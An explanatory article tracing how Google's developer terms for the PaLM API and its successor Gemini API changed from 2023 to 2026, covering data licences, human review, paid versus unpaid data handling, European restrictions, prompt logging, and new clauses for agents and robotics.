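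Google still blocks some requests to its newest models. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work, found that Google's filters ended three runs of Gemini 4 and one of Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four were on suspicious tasks rather than the matched versions used for comparison. The error message referred only to "Gemini's filters", so it is unclear whether these were the adjustable filters or protections that developers cannot turn off.

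## Data use and the replacement by the Gemini API terms

Google received every prompt that developers sent to PaLM, even when a filter blocked the answer. The Additional Terms set out what Google could do with those prompts.

### The data clauses of 2023

The May 10 version gave Google and its affiliates a licence to use developers' submissions to "provide, improve, and develop" its products, services and machine learning technologies. The licence covered prompts typed into MakerSuite and those sent by a developer's software. If a shop wrote a prompt containing sample product descriptions, Google could use all of it to train a later model. The terms set no time limit on this use and offered no way to opt out.

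Google paired the licence with a ban on submitting sensitive or personal information. The ban was easy to follow while the API was only for testing, because staff could use made-up customer details. Following it became much harder on August 28, when Google allowed production use but kept the ban. Suppose the shop put a PaLM chatbot on its website, and a customer included a name and address in a complaint about a missing parcel. The shop's software would send the message to Google, and the shop would apparently be in breach, even though the customer had written the message. To comply, the shop would have had to remove such details from every message before sending it.

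In August, Google also disclosed that human reviewers "may read, annotate, and process" inputs and outputs. It promised to disconnect the text from the developer's Google account and API key before a reviewer saw it. This hides which developer sent a prompt but does not remove a customer's name from the prompt itself, which may be why the same paragraph ends with a ban on personal information. The reviews may have started before August, since the May licence was probably broad enough to allow them.

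The paragraph Google added on September 20 was more favorable to developers. Google promised to use data uploaded for tuning only for that purpose. It could keep the data with the tuned model to re-tune it when the supported models changed, but deleting the tuned model would also delete the data.

A company's tuning examples therefore had much better protection than its prompts. If a newspaper uploaded 500 edited headlines to teach PaLM its house style, Google could use them only for that purpose. But Google could use the same headlines for other purposes if an editor pasted them into an ordinary prompt. The general licence apparently also covered prompts sent to the tuned model, since Google's promise applied only to data uploaded for tuning.

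### From MakerSuite to Google AI Studio

On December 13, Banks and Gokturk (2023) announced in *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* that outside developers could use Gemini Pro, a model from the family that succeeded PaLM. MakerSuite became Google AI Studio. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini now live for developers with free access via Google AI Studio*, developers could make 60 free requests a minute, and Google would use the inputs and outputs to improve the model.

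Google's archive lists a version of the developer terms with the same date, so a December 2023 version exists. It is unclear whether its title already included Gemini's name. Its data clauses were probably the same as September's. ZDNET's *What developers trying out Google Gemini should know about their data*, published the following week, quotes a sentence about deleting tuning data that appears verbatim in both the September 2023 and February 2024 versions.

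ZDNET seems to have misread the terms when it reported that Google used developers' data to "tune models". In the September and February versions, Google promises to use tuning data only for tuning. A Google spokesperson told ZDNET that human review was "a necessary step of the model improvement process", and that Google would go on using data from AI Studio even after a developer had moved to Vertex AI. Moving to Google Cloud therefore protected only a developer's later prompts.

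### How much of the PaLM contract carried over

The Gemini terms of February 15, 2024, are mostly the September text with new product names. Google kept the rules on age, regions, medicine and powering another API, and the paragraphs on human review, personal information and tuning. Apart from the weaker promise to review applications with loosened filters, it made three changes of substance:

- It dropped the label "limited general availability" and barred production use only for services marked "Private Preview". On March 20, Google shortened this to "Preview", which took in public previews too.
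- It extended the content licence to files such as images and documents.
- It banned models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio, instead of the PaLM API or MakerSuite.

The third change also widened the ban on competing models. PaLM's text model handled only text, while one of the first Gemini models could also read images. A company developing a model to caption photographs might not have been competing with the PaLM API, but it would probably have been competing with the Gemini API. In May 2024, Google extended the ban to models that compete with "the Services", which covers any Google developer service that refers to these terms, so the ban now grows whenever Google adds one.

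### PaLM's last months

These changes also affected developers who had never used Gemini. Google stated on its page of older PaLM guides that the Gemini terms governed use of the PaLM API. The page is undated, so it is unclear exactly when the Gemini terms began to apply to PaLM developers, but it was probably between December 2023 and February 2024.

Google shut down the PaLM API on August 15, 2024 (Google, 2024). Developers could no longer prompt a PaLM model, tune a new one, or run one they had already tuned. The shutdown did not apply to PaLM on Vertex AI.

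Google's notice does not mention the tuning data. Under the contract, Google could keep it for re-tuning and had promised to delete it only when the developer deleted the tuned model. A developer who had stopped using PaLM without deleting the tuned model could not tell from either document whether Google still had the data.

### Paid and Unpaid Services

The largest change to the data rules came on May 2, 2024, when Google divided its services into Paid and Unpaid. Google agreed not to use prompts or responses from Paid Services to improve its products, and to handle them as a data processor, a company that processes personal data only on a customer's behalf. For Unpaid Services, Google kept the licence and the human reviewers. The ban on sensitive and personal information now applied only to Unpaid Services, so the shop with the chatbot could solve its problem by switching to a Paid Service.

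For paying users, Google's ordinary Privacy Policy still applied to account settings, billing history, IP addresses and usage details, including records of when a prompt triggered a safety filter.

Google also stated for the first time that it "won't claim ownership" of generated content, a question the 2023 terms had left open. For Unpaid Services, it extended its licence to cover responses as well as prompts. The two changes are probably related, because if Google does not own a response, it may need the developer's permission to reuse it.

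At first, a service counted as Paid only when Google was charging for it. AI Studio was free, so a developer who paid for the API but drafted prompts in AI Studio was still giving Google those drafts. Google had changed this by May 20, 2025, according to a copy of the terms in a public database of software licences. Once a developer activated a billing account, all use of the API and AI Studio counted as Paid for data purposes, even when it was free.

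Under the version of March 23, 2026, AI Studio is a Paid Service if the user's account has access to any Cloud project with active billing, or is a Workspace enterprise account. The API is a Paid Service only when the request goes through a project with active billing. For example, a developer might have one billed project for a live application and an unbilled one for experiments. Google may not use an experimental prompt typed into AI Studio to improve its products, but it may use the same prompt if the developer sends it through the API with the unbilled project's key. Developers could easily miss this difference, particularly if they remember the 2025 wording.

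### The European exception

On May 14, 2024, Google added two rules for the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Developers may offer applications to users in these countries only through Paid Services. Developers located in these countries get the data protections of Paid Services even when they pay nothing.

A student in Ohio with a free key would therefore break the contract by letting a friend in Berlin use her application. The friend could still experiment for free in AI Studio, and Google could not use his prompts to improve its products. Google gave no reason in the terms, but it was probably European data protection law. If PaLM was still free at that point, developers using it could not offer their applications in these countries during its last three months.

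### Logging of paid prompts

Google soon limited the privacy of Paid Services. Willison's *Preview* quotes an email from Google announcing that it would log paid prompts and responses from December 13, 2024. Google would keep them for 55 days, use them only to detect abuse and make legally required disclosures, and not train models on them. This change worried the interactive fiction writer who posted on Google's forum. The archive lists a version of the terms from December 20 but none from December 13, so the new terms may have come a week late.

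Willison pointed out that someone might be able to subpoena Google for a developer's logged calls. He was unsure how much had changed, because Google already seemed to keep logs for 30 days. He had trouble finding that figure in writing, however. The May 2024 terms mentioned only that Google might store or cache paid prompts "transiently".

The 55-day period is not in the contract either. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions say Google logs paid prompts for "a limited period of time", so it could keep them longer without amending the terms. The terms also do not prevent a person from reading the logs. Google's help page on its Prohibited Use Policy mentions human reviewers who look for misuse and makes no exception for paying customers. The logging clause is still much narrower than the 2023 licence, because it lets Google use the logs only to enforce its rules, keep the service secure and obey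 the law.

### Restrictions that Google loosened and tightened

Between May 2 and May 14, 2024, Google dropped the ban on using its API to power another API. A company can now, for example, sell mood scores for customer reviews through its own API, though the API Terms still forbid products that do substantially the same thing as Google's. By May 2025, Google had also removed the sentence that prohibited using preview services in production.

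Over the same year, Google widened the ban on copying its models. The PaLM terms had protected only the underlying models, but by May 20, 2025, the ban covered every part of Google's services, including the data behind the models. Google also added reverse engineering to the ban, but the API Terms already prohibited that, so the important addition is probably the data. The clause has no exception for research, so a researcher who gets a model to reproduce its training text, to find out whether it has memorised private information, may now be in breach even if she isn't trying to copy the model.

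Google is strictest about answers that draw on its search engine through a feature called Grounding with Google Search. Developers may not train on these answers or "otherwise learn from" them. A shop that trained its review classifier on grounded answers would therefore break the terms even if it did not compete with Google. The terms similarly ban training on data from Google Maps.

Between 2025 and 2026, Google extended how long developers may store search-grounded answers. The limit had been 30 days for evaluating how they displayed the answers and six months for keeping them in a user's chat history. It is now two years for both. Google keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days, even for paying customers.

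### Agents and robots

The PaLM terms governed a service that returned text or embeddings. By March 2026, the Gemini API terms that replaced them also covered models that can operate a computer or control a robot, and Google had added a clause for each. Neither clause was in the May 20, 2025 version.

Under the clause on "agentic services", developers are solely responsible for what the service does. They must decide whether it suits the task, authorise its access to data and systems, and supervise it in production. They also may not "automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation". For example, if an agent booking a flight stops to ask whether it should pay, the developer may not write code that always answers yes. It is less clear whether a customer could approve all purchases under $50 in advance, since a person would have made that choice, but not for the particular flight.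 The clause also does not specify which actions require a request, so its value depends on how often the service requests confirmation.

In the robotics clause, Google warns that it has not tested its robotics models with every make of hardware and that they may behave unpredictably, so developers operate their robots at their own risk. The clause also bans safety-critical uses, including those in healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A hobby arm that sorts toy bricks is presumably allowed, but the ban probably covers factory arms that work next to people, and so a good deal of ordinary industrial robotics.

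The robotics clause may date from September 25, 2025. Google's archive lists a version of the terms from that day. SiliconANGLE's *Google's newest AI models make robots more intelligent and capable* (2025) reported that Google released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that helps robots to reason, on the same day. *Google Aims at Intelligent Robotics, Heralds a Milestone Towards "AGI"* notes that developers could get this model through the Gemini API. The matching dates suggest a connection, but Google could have added the clause in a later version.

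### The version in force

The 2026 terms also restrict who may use the service. Google had allowed personal testing of PaLM, but it now reserves the Gemini API and AI Studio for "professional or business purposes, not for consumer use". The student in Ohio may therefore have a second problem if her application is only a hobby.

The March 23, 2026, update coincided with new ways of paying. According to Change Radar's *Google API Changes & Updates*, developers on the prepaid plan buy at least $10 of credit, which expires after 12 months. Their access to the Gemini API stops when the balance reaches zero.

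No later version of the Gemini terms is known. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to contracts, found the same date on the document on October 21, 2026. Google changed the separate terms for Antigravity, its coding tool, around the end of November. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that people who break Antigravity's rules will now lose access only to the tool, not to their whole Google account. The change followed an outcry over one developer's suspended account. Google makes no such promise in the Gemini terms.

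The table compares the main clauses in four versions, without the filter clause.

| Subject | May 2023 | August 2023 | February 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Personal or internal testing | Production allowed | Production allowed, except private previews | Professional or business use |
| Minors | Adult users only | No applications aimed at or likely to attract under-18s | Same | Same |
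| Google's use of prompts to improve products | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unpaid Services only |
| Human review to improve products | Not mentioned | Inputs and outputs | Same | Unpaid Services only |
| Personal information | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned in Unpaid Services |
| Tuning data | No specific rule | No specific rule | For tuning only | Same |
| Competing models | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
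| Extraction | Models | Models | Models | Any component, including data |
| Powering another API | No specific rule | Banned | Banned | No specific rule |
| Medical advice | Disclaimer | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Applications for European users | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Paid Services only |
| Agents and robots | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Developer responsible; safety-critical robots banned |
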